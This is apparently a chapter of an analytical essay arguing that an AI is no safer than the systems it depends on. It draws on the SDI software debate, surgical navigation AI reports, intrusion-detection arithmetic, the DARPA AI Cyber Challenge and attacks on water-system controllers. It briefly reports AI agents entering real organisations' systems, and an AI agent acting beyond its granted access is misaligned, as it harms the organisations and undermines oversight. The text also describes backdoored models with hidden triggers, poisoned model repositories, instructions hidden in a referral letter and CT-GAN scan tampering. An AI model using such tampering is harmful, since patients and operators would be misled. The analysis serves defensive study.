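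The panel that Parnas had left gave the fullest reply. In December 1985 the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* concluded that the software was feasible if the rest of the system was designed to make it feasible. The panel expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines of error-free code, and it agreed that there could be no full-scale test short of a war. It also criticized the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something they could add quickly at the end for less than 5% of the total cost. The panel called this the "applique approach". It is close to cure-all reasoning, because the contractors assumed that a clever component added late would make any system design work.

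The panel proposed making the parts less dependent on one another. Close coordination between weapons, for example to keep two from shooting at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20% and would cause many technical difficulties. Loosely linked groups of satellites could fight separately, and engineers could test one group and infer how the others would perform. Planners already reasoned this way about offensive missiles. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they could expect roughly the same proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

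That inference requires failures to be independent, and satellites running the same program would fail on the same inputs. The Eastport Study Group therefore wanted different designs at several levels of the system. This would help, but less than one might hope, as Knight and Leveson showed with 27 programs. An enemy who attacked the software directly would be a bigger problem. The panel considered how far to account for attacks on the defence system itself to be one of several questions beyond its expertise, but this is the central question in Neumann's warning.

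Much of the disagreement between Parnas and the panel was about the shield's purpose. Parnas judged it by Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which required a shield that was almost perfect. The panel expected early versions to fall far short of that, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure an attack would succeed. Software might be trustworthy enough to make an enemy hesitate but not nearly trustworthy enough to replace a country's other defences.

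The two sides never settled the dispute. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) complained that Parnas and another critic were responding to their own concerns rather than to the panel's report. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would cause the shield to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* called the office's assertions incorrect. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so neither side was proved right.

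Parnas returned to AI in 2017 with *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, another column in Neumann's Inside Risks series. He recalled examining a 1967 doctoral thesis about a program that appeared to understand drawings and answer typed questions about them. The program worked when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The student's supervisor, the Turing Award winner Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Someone demonstrating a program chooses inputs to show that it works, while an attacker chooses them to make it fail.

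The column is weaker on what AI can do. Parnas wrote that conventional mathematical methods outperform neural networks, the technique behind most AI today, but by 2017 neural networks had overtaken the older methods at recognising images. His claim that we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works is too strict, because a good record of outcomes can justify some reliance on a device that nobody fully understands, as it does for Waymo's cars in ordinary traffic. His advice was sounder. He told people to ask whether a machine is trustworthy enough to use, and to be hesitant about AI wherever its answers matter.

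### AI in the operating theatre

Surgeons who treat chronic sinusitis work close to the brain and the arteries that supply it, and often cannot see exactly where their instruments are. The TruDi Navigation System is a device that shows them the instruments' position. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would now use machine learning, which it called "a leap forward". According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

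In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

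One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the device "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If true, this is a case of adding AI for its own sake. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the device. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

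Integra is right about what the reports can prove. The rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). But the published counts do not include the number of operations, and if surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the risk in each operation would not have changed. People may also have become more willing to report problems after the company advertised the AI, or after the first lawsuit. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that nobody can use them alone to assign blame.

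The reports also don't show which part of the device was at fault. Most of them allege that TruDi gave the wrong position for an instrument. Acclarent described the recognition of anatomy and the planning of a path as AI, and these functions may or may not affect the position on the screen. The fault could lie in the AI, the instrument tracking, the data exchange between them, or the surgeon's use of them. To find out whether AI made the device more dangerous, an investigator would have to compare how often injuries occurred in similar patients operated on with and without the AI. For a patient deciding whether to have the operation, it is enough to know how often people are harmed when surgeons use the device compared with when they don't.

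Reuters found other cases in which the problem may lie outside the AI. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and said that its device had missed only one such event and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other incidents to problems in displaying the data or to "user confusion". Medtronic may well be right about its AI, but detecting a dangerous rhythm does not help if the cardiologist cannot see it on the screen.

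These cases are weak evidence about medical AI in general. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices that use AI, and at least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are a stronger sign of trouble. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices need no test on patients before they reach the market. Their makers can instead point to an earlier device, often one without AI, which leaves it unclear what the AI changed.

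### Can AI secure the systems around it?

Neumann's warning assumes that the systems around the AI will stay untrustworthy. Someone who sees AI as a remedy could reply that AI will repair them. It might do so by detecting intruders on a network or by finding and fixing the vulnerabilities they would exploit.

Noticing intruders is harder than it sounds, because attacks are so rare among the things that happen on a network. Suppose that a hospital's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and that ten of them are malicious. An AI detector raises an alarm for 99% of the malicious events and for only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

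*P*(malicious | alarm) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of events that are malicious (0.00001), *d* is the detection rate (0.99) and *f* is the false alarm rate (0.001). This comes to just under 1%. On an average day the detector raises about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, the hospital needs more than ten analysts working eight-hour shifts, nearly all of whose time goes on harmless events.

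Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because it would catch only one more malicious event every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 harmless events would leave ten false alarms a day, so about half of all alarms would be real. A buyer who knows only the advertised 99% detection rate therefore knows almost nothing about whether the product would be useful.

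The calculation somewhat understates the detector's usefulness, because an intruder usually does more than one thing. If one person caused all ten malicious events and misses were independent, a detector that caught each event with a probability of only one half would miss all ten about once in a thousand times. The hospital could accept this low detection rate in return for far fewer false alarms. But the intruder can try to choose actions that the detector often misses, and then the misses are not independent.

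The case for AI that finds and repairs flaws is much stronger. The best public test of such AI so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, but they also had the organisers' records. Seven teams entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for large language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. They wrote most of these by hand, modelled on old flaws, so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a repair that closed the flaw and left the program working. The organisers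 tested each repair against the triggering inputs found by all the teams.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. At that rate of improvement, a contest held now would probably give better results.

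This is evidence that AI can make software safer, and it weakens any argument that treats the surrounding systems as beyond repair. But even combined, the seven systems left 20 of the 63 planted flaws unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language common in the software inside machines.

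The contest also covered less of the equipment in hospitals and factories than its totals suggest. It included three programs for medical images and records, but Zhang and colleagues list no planted flaws in them, so the 68% includes no results for medical software. Five projects went unscored because the organisers had not supplied the small test programs that feed inputs to the code. They included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, which connects such devices to a network.

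A software fix protects no one until it is installed on the device. The contest ended when the source code was fixed, but a hospital seldom has the source code for its infusion pumps and could not safely install its own version if it did. The manufacturer has to build the new software, test it and deliver it to every owner. After flaws in remote-management software were reported in 2022, more than 100 companies had products to check. AI can cut the time needed to fix source code from weeks to minutes without making the other steps much faster.

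Some equipment will never get the repair. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, the device may have no means of accepting an update, or the owner may be unable to stop the plant long enough to install one. Discovering a flaw in such a device can leave the owner worse off, because attackers can use AI to look for the same flaw. The owner can replace the device, disconnect it, or restrict what can reach it and what relies on it. AI may help the owner decide which to do first, but it cannot make the old device trustworthy.

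### A person to catch the errors

The safety of the total system depends partly on what people do once the AI is in place. Defenders of a risky use of AI often say that a person will check its output, but that person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of the checks one would otherwise have made. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas described how this might arise. People come to rely on a program because it is nearly always right, and may then overlook its mistakes. Even those who notice a mistake may not be ready to carry on without the program.

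The tumour detector described earlier misses five tumours in every hundred, and a radiologist working alone might miss ten. If she still reads every scan as carefully as she would without the program, and is no more likely to miss the tumours that the program misses, together they miss only one tumour in 200. If she looks only at the spots the program has marked, they miss at least one in 20, which is at least ten times as many with the same program and the same radiologist.

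A radiologist who checks the program's work will very likely become less attentive. If one scan in 200 shows a tumour and the program misses one tumour in 20, then one scan in 4,000 contains a tumour it missed. At 50 scans a day, she will see such a scan about once every 80 working days. On nearly all the other days, reading the unmarked scans carefully will turn up nothing the program missed, and a more accurate program would give her even less practice at catching its mistakes. If she stops reading carefully, she may not learn of a missed tumour until a patient comes back ill.

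These figures show why people might stop checking an AI's answers, but not how much checking declines. To measure that, researchers would have to observe the same clinicians working with and without an AI, and mix some wrong answers into the AI's output. The wrong answers would have to be rare. Clinicians who find the AI wrong on one scan in five will soon become suspicious, and the experiment could then make human checking look better than it would be in a hospital.

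Unlike the radiologist, who is in danger of believing the machine too readily, an analyst who watches for intruders is in danger of ignoring it. With 1,000 false alarms for every ten true ones, she could dismiss every alarm without looking and be right 99% of the time.

Some people who oversee AI systems have nothing to check the output against. Surgeons use a navigation system because they cannot see the tip of the instrument. In one of the TruDi lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see those records, and the case is still open. If the position on the screen was wrong, as the suit claims, watching the screen more carefully would not have helped the surgeon.

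In other uses, people have too little time to catch the software's mistakes. The Eastport Study Group thought sensors in orbit could give leaders more warning of an attack, and so more time to decide how to respond. But in the last stage of the defence, after the warheads re-entered the atmosphere, the weapons might have as little as 40 seconds to stop them. An officer could hardly read a list of targets in that time, let alone find one that the software had wrongly left out.

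## Why an AI is no safer than the systems it depends on

People often cannot catch an AI's mistakes, so much depends on whether the equipment around it gives it a fair chance of being right. Neumann's warning packs an argument about that equipment into one sentence. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. What an AI does depends on its inputs, its weights (the numbers that developers adjust in training), the software and hardware that run it, and the path that carries its output.
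2. The surrounding system supplies all of these.
3. Attackers compromise surrounding systems often enough to matter.
4. The AI usually cannot tell when they have done so.

If the premises are true, a test result holds only for the configuration the testers examined, and only if nobody has tampered with it. Once that configuration is altered, the AI's behavior is no longer predictable, because nobody has observed how it behaves in the altered one.

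### What the surroundings supply

Smith and Ingram (2025) are researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on American nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describes a deployed AI as one piece of software connected to sensors, data stores and other equipment. It lists five things an attacker could target: the trained model, its data, the software libraries it uses, the environment it runs in, and the hardware. A hospital's tumour detector relies on all five, and on whatever carries its answer to the clinician.

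*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering robots and other machines under AI control, points out that the same command can have different physical results depending on the state of the machine. Even an order to stop can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load.

The dependence described in the first premise can be loose. A tumour detector usually gives the same answer if a few pixels are noisy, and a server with two power supplies keeps running when one fails. Most accidents leave the decision unchanged, but an attacker looks for a change that alters it. Redundancy also helps less than it seems to if the duplicate parts share software, communications, calibration or power, as the survey warns they may. The premise is safest if it says only that the AI's behaviour *can* depend on each of these things, which is enough for the argument.

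A manufacturer could dispute the second premise by saying that its AI is self-contained. A bedside monitor might run its own model on its own chip, with its own sensor and no network connection, so nobody could alter its readings from another country.

However, somebody built the model elsewhere and loaded it onto the device. Smith and Ingram write that most organisations find it too expensive to collect and label enough data, so they rely on public or commercial collections. Many also start from models that strangers trained. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a year later people were still finding them. In late 2022 attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building AI. It collected user names and private files from the computers of developers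 who installed it. The attackers aimed to steal data, but code with the same access might also have altered a model.

To fit a model on a small device, engineers usually store its weights less precisely. The device then runs a different version from the one the developers trained, and an attacker may be able to exploit the conversion. A self-contained monitor is still safer than a connected one, because it has fewer dependencies and the remaining ones are harder to reach while it is in use. That is a good reason to build devices this way, but they are still no safer than the systems they depend on.

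### How often is often enough?

Suppose that an AI makes critical decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong when everything around it is working properly. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that its supply path is compromised, meaning anything that brings it its inputs, model and software or carries its output away, and that a compromise always makes the decision wrong. The total risk of a wrong decision is

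*R* = *cw* + (1 − *c*)*e*

where *c* is the chance of a compromise (0.05), *w* is the chance that a decision made during a compromise is wrong (1), and *e* is the AI's ordinary error rate (0.001). This gives 5.095%. The table compares two ways of improving the system, first with these figures and then for an attacker who spoils only one decision in 100.

| | Ordinary error rate | Chance of compromise | Wrong during a compromise | Total risk |
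|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 100% | 5.095% |
| Model ten times better | 0.01% | 5% | 100% | 5.01% |
| Compromise half as likely | 0.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Selective attacker | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.145% |
| Selective attacker, model ten times better | 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Selective attacker, compromise half as likely | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.12% |

In the first three rows, almost all the risk comes from the supply path. Even a perfect model would leave a risk of 5%, because improving the model does not reduce *cw*.

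In the last three rows, a selective attacker does much less damage, and improving the model reduces the risk more than improving the defences. If only one of the starting figures changes, a tenfold better model is the better choice when a compromise spoils fewer than about 3.5% of decisions, when the chance of compromise is below about 0.18%, or when the AI's ordinary error rate is above about 2.8%. The tumour detector described earlier misses 5% of tumours, so its hospital would gain more by improving the model, even with a 5% chance of compromise. The example supports Neumann only when the AI is already very accurate and the systems it depends on are fairly easy to attack.

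One way to interpret the 5% is as the share of time that an attacker controls the system, which is roughly how often intruders get in multiplied by how long they stay. If an intruder gets in once every 20 years and stays for a year, the system is compromised 5% of the time. If the owner removes the intruder after 42 days, the figure drops to 0.58%, and after five days it drops to 0.07%. Those two periods come from Lee (2026). *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* reports that industrial firms with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Robert Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, so he has an interest in the comparison, and firms that monitor well probably do other things well too. But the arithmetic shows that an owner can greatly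 reduce the risk by removing intruders sooner, even if break-ins remain just as frequent.

Someone deciding whether to adopt an AI needs to compare the risk with it to the risk without it, because the supply path often existed before the AI. An intruder who can replace a patient's scan with somebody else's can also mislead a radiologist who works without AI. The comparison should count against the AI only the risk it adds, for example when it needs a new Internet connection or when people drop a check that used to catch swapped scans. Apart from that added risk, the 5% is a reason to repair the network whether or not the hospital buys the AI.

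### Weapons that testers could take over

On the third premise, Neumann wrote in Communications of the ACM only that exploits against less critical systems, such as Internet-connected household devices, were "surprisingly easy to perpetrate". Better evidence comes from authorized attempts to break into important systems and from investigations of real break-ins.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) was the first report on the cybersecurity of weapons by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It drew on reports of tests that the Department of Defense carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Most of the weapons had major vulnerabilities. Test teams with fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed. In one case, they found a password on the Internet. In another, the developers had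 fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test, and the team used the same ones to take control again.

Some of the officials in charge of these weapons thought the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The testers replied that an enemy has more time and money. Test teams usually had a few days or weeks, and one had only 41 hours, while a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same weapon. The tests also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill. The testers' argument is stronger, at least where a rival state is the likely attacker.

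Still, the findings do not show how vulnerable the whole American arsenal was. GAO did not choose its programmes at random, and the developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. At least one weapon did fairly well. Lygaas, who reported on the findings at the time, said one test found that it kept out remote intruders but not insiders. Most importantly, the people who broke in were testers, so their success does not show that an enemy ever broke in, only that one could have.

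The department has changed its rules since 2014 to require more attention to cybersecurity, which GAO called a step in the right direction. But the new rules applied mainly to new weapons, which take years to reach service, while old ones stay in use for decades. The Air Force plans to fly its B-52 bombers, a 1950s design, through the 2050s. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the two programmes giving the B-52 new engines and a new radar each plan to run cybersecurity tests only after production has started. The department's guidance called for these tests during development, when there is more time and money to fix flaws. The radar programme's officials say that the radar is a mature design already in use on some fighters. That is reassuring about the radar itself, but less so about how it will work with the bomber's other systems, where Neumann would expect trouble.

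The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee such tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational test office, which the Secretary of Defense ordered in May 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that 96 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were cut. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons. Reduced oversight makes it less likely that anyone will find existing security flaws in weapons.

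### Intruders in phone networks and waterworks

Reports of attacks on infrastructure often don't distinguish between exposure, intrusion and physical harm. Exposure means that an attacker could reach a system, intrusion means that an attacker has got in, and physical harm means that an attacker has damaged equipment, interrupted a service or hurt somebody. The evidence is strongest for exposure and weakest for physical harm.

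Intruders may stay in a network for years without doing visible damage. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of several American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. In November 2024 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that hackers working for China had broken into several telecommunications companies. That group, known as Salt Typhoon, stole call records and the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. China denies involvement in both cases.

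These two cases show that intruders can stay for a long time in networks that other systems rely on. If a group breaks into a network once in 20 years and stays for five, the network is compromised a quarter of the time. But nobody has reported that either group altered data being sent to an AI. An intruder who only listens causes no wrong decisions, so *w* is zero until he interferes.

In 2026 attackers interfered with physical equipment by targeting programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and measure pressure. CSO Online's *Iran‑linked PLC attacks cause real‑world disruption at critical US infra sites* (2026) reports that in April six US federal agencies blamed Iran-affiliated groups for compromising controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March, during the war between the United States and Iran.

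A larger wave followed in late July, when attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that someone was changing the network addresses and passwords of controllers so that operators could no longer monitor or control them. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes, and some utilities told people to boil their water. Others ran their equipment by hand. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026), published by CNN at the end of July, reports that nobody had reported any contamination by then. It also notes that the hacks were not complicated, because the controllers were connected to the Internet with weak protection.

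Responsibility for the July attacks is less clear than for the earlier ones. Officials treated Iran as a suspect but had made no formal finding, and they were wary of a false flag, an attack designed to make someone else look guilty. In August, Musheno (2026) called the attacks Iranian outright in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for a Washington think tank. Two days later, Jones (2026) still described Iran-linked groups as suspects in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. The answer hardly matters to a utility deciding how to protect its pumps, because anyone can reach a controller on the open Internet.

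The attackers did not need any AI at the waterworks, but an AI that managed the pumps would get its pressure readings from these controllers and send its commands through them. An AI in a Minnesota pumping station would have lost its readings and its control of the pumps, as the human operators did. Lee writes that operators are already moving AI into this role, with trials in battery, solar and wind farms.

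### AI as the attacker's tool

On 19 August 2026 five American agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), warned of another set of attacks on controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI to write programs that break into Siemens S7 controllers and are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The most heavily attacked sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies think AI has "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to write such programs, but they give no measurements.

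The agencies describe the threat as active rather than theoretical, but most of the activity they report is preparation. The attackers look for exposed controllers, try out their programs and sometimes read or change data. The agencies judge that the attackers are studying their targets so they can cause disruption later. The agencies list accidents and damaged equipment only as possible outcomes, and they do not name a culprit. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a link to the suspected Iranian attacks on water systems, but this is the magazine's own inference.

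The controllers under attack include Siemens's safety models, which are meant to shut a process down when something goes wrong. An engineer worried about an AI might reasonably put such a controller between the AI and the machinery. If an attacker can reach both, the protection may fail at the same time as the AI.

As attacks take less effort, more small targets become worth attacking. John Watters, a security executive quoted by SC Media, describes a typical small water utility where one person looks after everything from e-mail to the treatment plant's controllers. His company sells security services, but the point is plausible. Attackers can copy a program that works on one S7 controller and use it on thousands of others, while each utility has to protect its own.

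The AI can also be the intruder. During 2026, AI developers' own agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) entered the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face's systems and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A hospital that gives an agent access to its network should therefore consider the harm the agent might do, as well as the risks the network poses to the agent.

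### What the attacks say about the third premise

| Case | Exposure | Intrusion | Physical harm | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons, tests of 2012–2017 | Major flaws in most weapons tested | By testers | None | Authorised testers |
| Volt Typhoon | Networks in several sectors | Yes, for five years or more in some cases | None reported | China, according to US and allied agencies |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecommunications networks | Yes, with theft of data | None reported | China, according to US agencies |
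| Controllers, from March 2026 | Controllers on the Internet | Yes | Disruption at some sites | Iran-affiliated groups, according to six US agencies |
| Water systems, July 2026 | Controllers on the Internet | Yes | Flooding, lost pressure, boil-water notices | Iran suspected, no formal finding |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Poorly protected controllers | Some reading and changing of data | None confirmed | Nobody named |

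The obvious objection is that these attacks rarely cause serious harm. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). His warning in the same testimony that poorly protected systems could suffer devastating consequences was a forecast.

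The numbers support the objection up to a point. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems under attack in the water sector in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. If each attack succeeded, hit a different utility and lasted all month, about 0.07% of the country's water systems would have been compromised throughout July. This is below 0.18%, the level above which better defences reduce the risk more than a tenfold better model does. On these figures, an average waterworks with a very accurate AI would reduce its risk more by improving the AI than by improving its defences.

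But few waterworks are average in this respect. The attackers went after controllers that were open to the Internet, and most systems may not have had any. If only 2,000 did (an illustrative figure), the rate among them would have been 5% in a single month. An owner who knows that nothing can reach the controllers from outside can assume a much lower risk than one who doesn't know. But many owners may be wrong about this. The Siemens advisory warns that a contractor may have remote access to a controller without the owner realising it is exposed.

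The third premise is therefore too general. Compromise is common enough to matter for systems that are easy to reach and for those that a capable state has reasons to attack, such as weapons and telephone networks. For a well-isolated system that nobody has much reason to attack, compromise may well be rarer than the AI's own mistakes. Owners can learn very little from a national average about which kind of system they have.

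### Whether the AI would notice

An AI depends on other systems for all its information about its surroundings. If an intruder replaces a patient's scan with a healthy person's, a tumour detector will correctly report that the scan it received shows no tumour. If the intruder changes the detector's answer after it is sent, the detector receives no sign of the change. If the intruder alters the model itself, any checks the model performs may also be unreliable. Smith and Ingram describe models with hidden triggers, which behave normally until they receive a particular input, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

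The people around the AI may not notice an intrusion either. In the weapons tests that GAO reviewed, one team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another went undiscovered even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. A third team rebooted a weapon system, but the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. On another weapon, the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so everyone had stopped paying attention to it.

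It can also take an investigation to tell an attack from an accident. In November 2026 a series of failures disrupted American banks, government networks and air travel. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that FBI cyber teams had examined the incidents from the start, and that officials attributed them to maintenance and technical changes. Lee writes that many industrial operators could not investigate failures in their own plants this way, because they record too little of what happens there. He argues that AI will make such investigations harder by adding automatic decisions that somebody would have to reconstruct.

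However, many compromises are obvious. The operators in Minnesota could hardly have missed that their controllers had stopped responding. An AI could also check its inputs against one another. If a pump is running and the valves are open but the pressure does not rise, something is wrong, and a program can raise an alarm without knowing whether the cause is a burst pipe or an intruder.

This objection holds for crude forgeries and for attackers who want to stop a service, because they have no need to hide. But an attacker who wants the AI to make a wrong decision succeeds only while the system seems healthy, so he would have to learn the process well enough to invent readings that agree with one another. According to Lee, a group called Kamacite spent months mapping control loops (the cycles of measuring and adjusting that keep a process steady) across American infrastructure. Such work is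 slow and expensive, so careful deception is probably much rarer than simple vandalism. The fourth premise is true mainly of attacks on integrity, since attacks on availability are usually obvious.

### What is left of the test results

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task, environment and body of evidence, and treats the claim as open again after any significant change. Owners can follow this rule when they make the changes themselves. For example, a hospital that installs a new scanner can test its tumour detector again. An intruder also changes the configuration, but the owners don't know about the change, so they don't test the system again.

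In the formula above, ordinary testing measures *e*, the error rate of a healthy system, but provides almost no information about *w*, the error rate of a compromised one. A manufacturer that reports only 99.9% accuracy has therefore left out two of the three numbers that determine the total risk.

Testers can fill part of the gap by compromising the system on purpose. They could feed false pressure readings to an AI that runs a waterworks and see how many of its decisions go wrong. This would be well worth doing, because it would measure *w* for the attacks they tried. It would not cover attacks they didn't think of, and experience with weapons suggests there might be many. GAO found that testers looked for the easiest way in and, once they had found it, had little time to look for others. In some tests they were not allowed to attack the contractor's own network, although a real enemy could.

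### Doesn't all software have this problem?

All four premises also apply to a pump controller without AI. It depends on its inputs, program and network, and it cannot detect when someone has tampered with them. If the argument counts against AI, it seems to count against nearly everything in a modern hospital.

Most of this objection is correct, which is why the remedies are mostly familiar. The agencies advise owners of Siemens controllers to take them off the Internet, install updates, strengthen access controls and watch for unusual activity. Owners should also compare the software on each controller with a "gold copy", a backup known to be good, and look for changes in its instructions. An engineer can often read those instructions and see, for example, that somebody has changed the pressure at which a valve opens from 5 bar to 50.

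An owner can protect a trained model in much the same way. Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures and checksums, which would reveal a change to even one of the model's weights. If the hospital has a good copy of its tumour detector and an attacker alters the one in use, the detector is no harder to check than the pump controller.

If somebody tampered with the training data or with a model that the developers downloaded, there is no good copy, and the signature proves only that the hospital received the same bad model that the developers sent. With an ordinary program, an inspector can still go back to the specification and ask why the valve opens at 50 bar. A tumour detector has no such specification, because nobody can define a tumour in pixels, any more than a pedestrian. The difference is one of degree, since specifications for ordinary software are often incomplete too, but even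 half a specification helps an inspector much more than examples alone.

Tampering with an AI can therefore look like ordinary error. Smith and Ingram expect attackers to seek such results, for example by making a model slightly less accurate or flooding its users with false alarms. Suppose someone has altered a tumour detector so that it misses 10% of tumours instead of 5%. Each miss looks like a mistake the program was already expected to make occasionally. To have a good chance of noticing that the rate has doubled, the hospital would need to know the true diagnosis for roughly 150 patients with tumours. At the rate assumed earlier, one tumour every four working days, a radiologist would need about 600 working days to see that many. Even then, the hospital would probably suspect a new scanner or a change in its patients before an intruder.

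## Integrity: how false data and altered models change what AI does

The hospital scan described at the beginning passes from the scanner across the network to an archive and an AI program, and then to a radiologist, whose report a surgeon acts on. An attacker can change the outcome at any of these steps. They can alter the scan before the program receives it, hide an instruction in the referral letter, corrupt the training data, change the model's weights in memory, or change the answer on its way to the radiologist. A power grid has a similar chain that starts with meters and ends with circuit breakers.

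### Scans with tumours added or removed

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) or removes them. The software blanks out a small cube of the scan and fills the gap with something that fits the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on large nodules (round lumps that may be cancer), fills the gap with a nodule. Another, trained on tiny harmless nodules, fills it with what looks like healthy lung. They trained each version for 26 hours on a single graphics card, using a free collection of 888 scans.

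The researchers tested the altered scans on three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and on an AI program that had won a million-dollar contest for diagnosing lung cancer. The first round had 80 scans: 30 with tumours added, 30 with tumours removed and 20 untouched. Nobody told the radiologists about the tampering. Before the second round, of 20 scans, they explained the attack to the radiologists and asked them to look for it.

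| Share of altered scans that led to the wrong diagnosis | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned (90 readings of each kind) | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, warned (15 readings of each kind) | 60% | 87% |
| AI program (30 scans of each kind) | 100% | 87% or 100% |

On the untouched scans in the first round, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms. There are two figures for the AI program because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives 100%, but its detailed results show that the program still found a cancer in four of the 30 patients. The detailed results also give 90% instead of 94% for the unwarned radiologists on removed tumours. Neither difference matters much to the conclusion.

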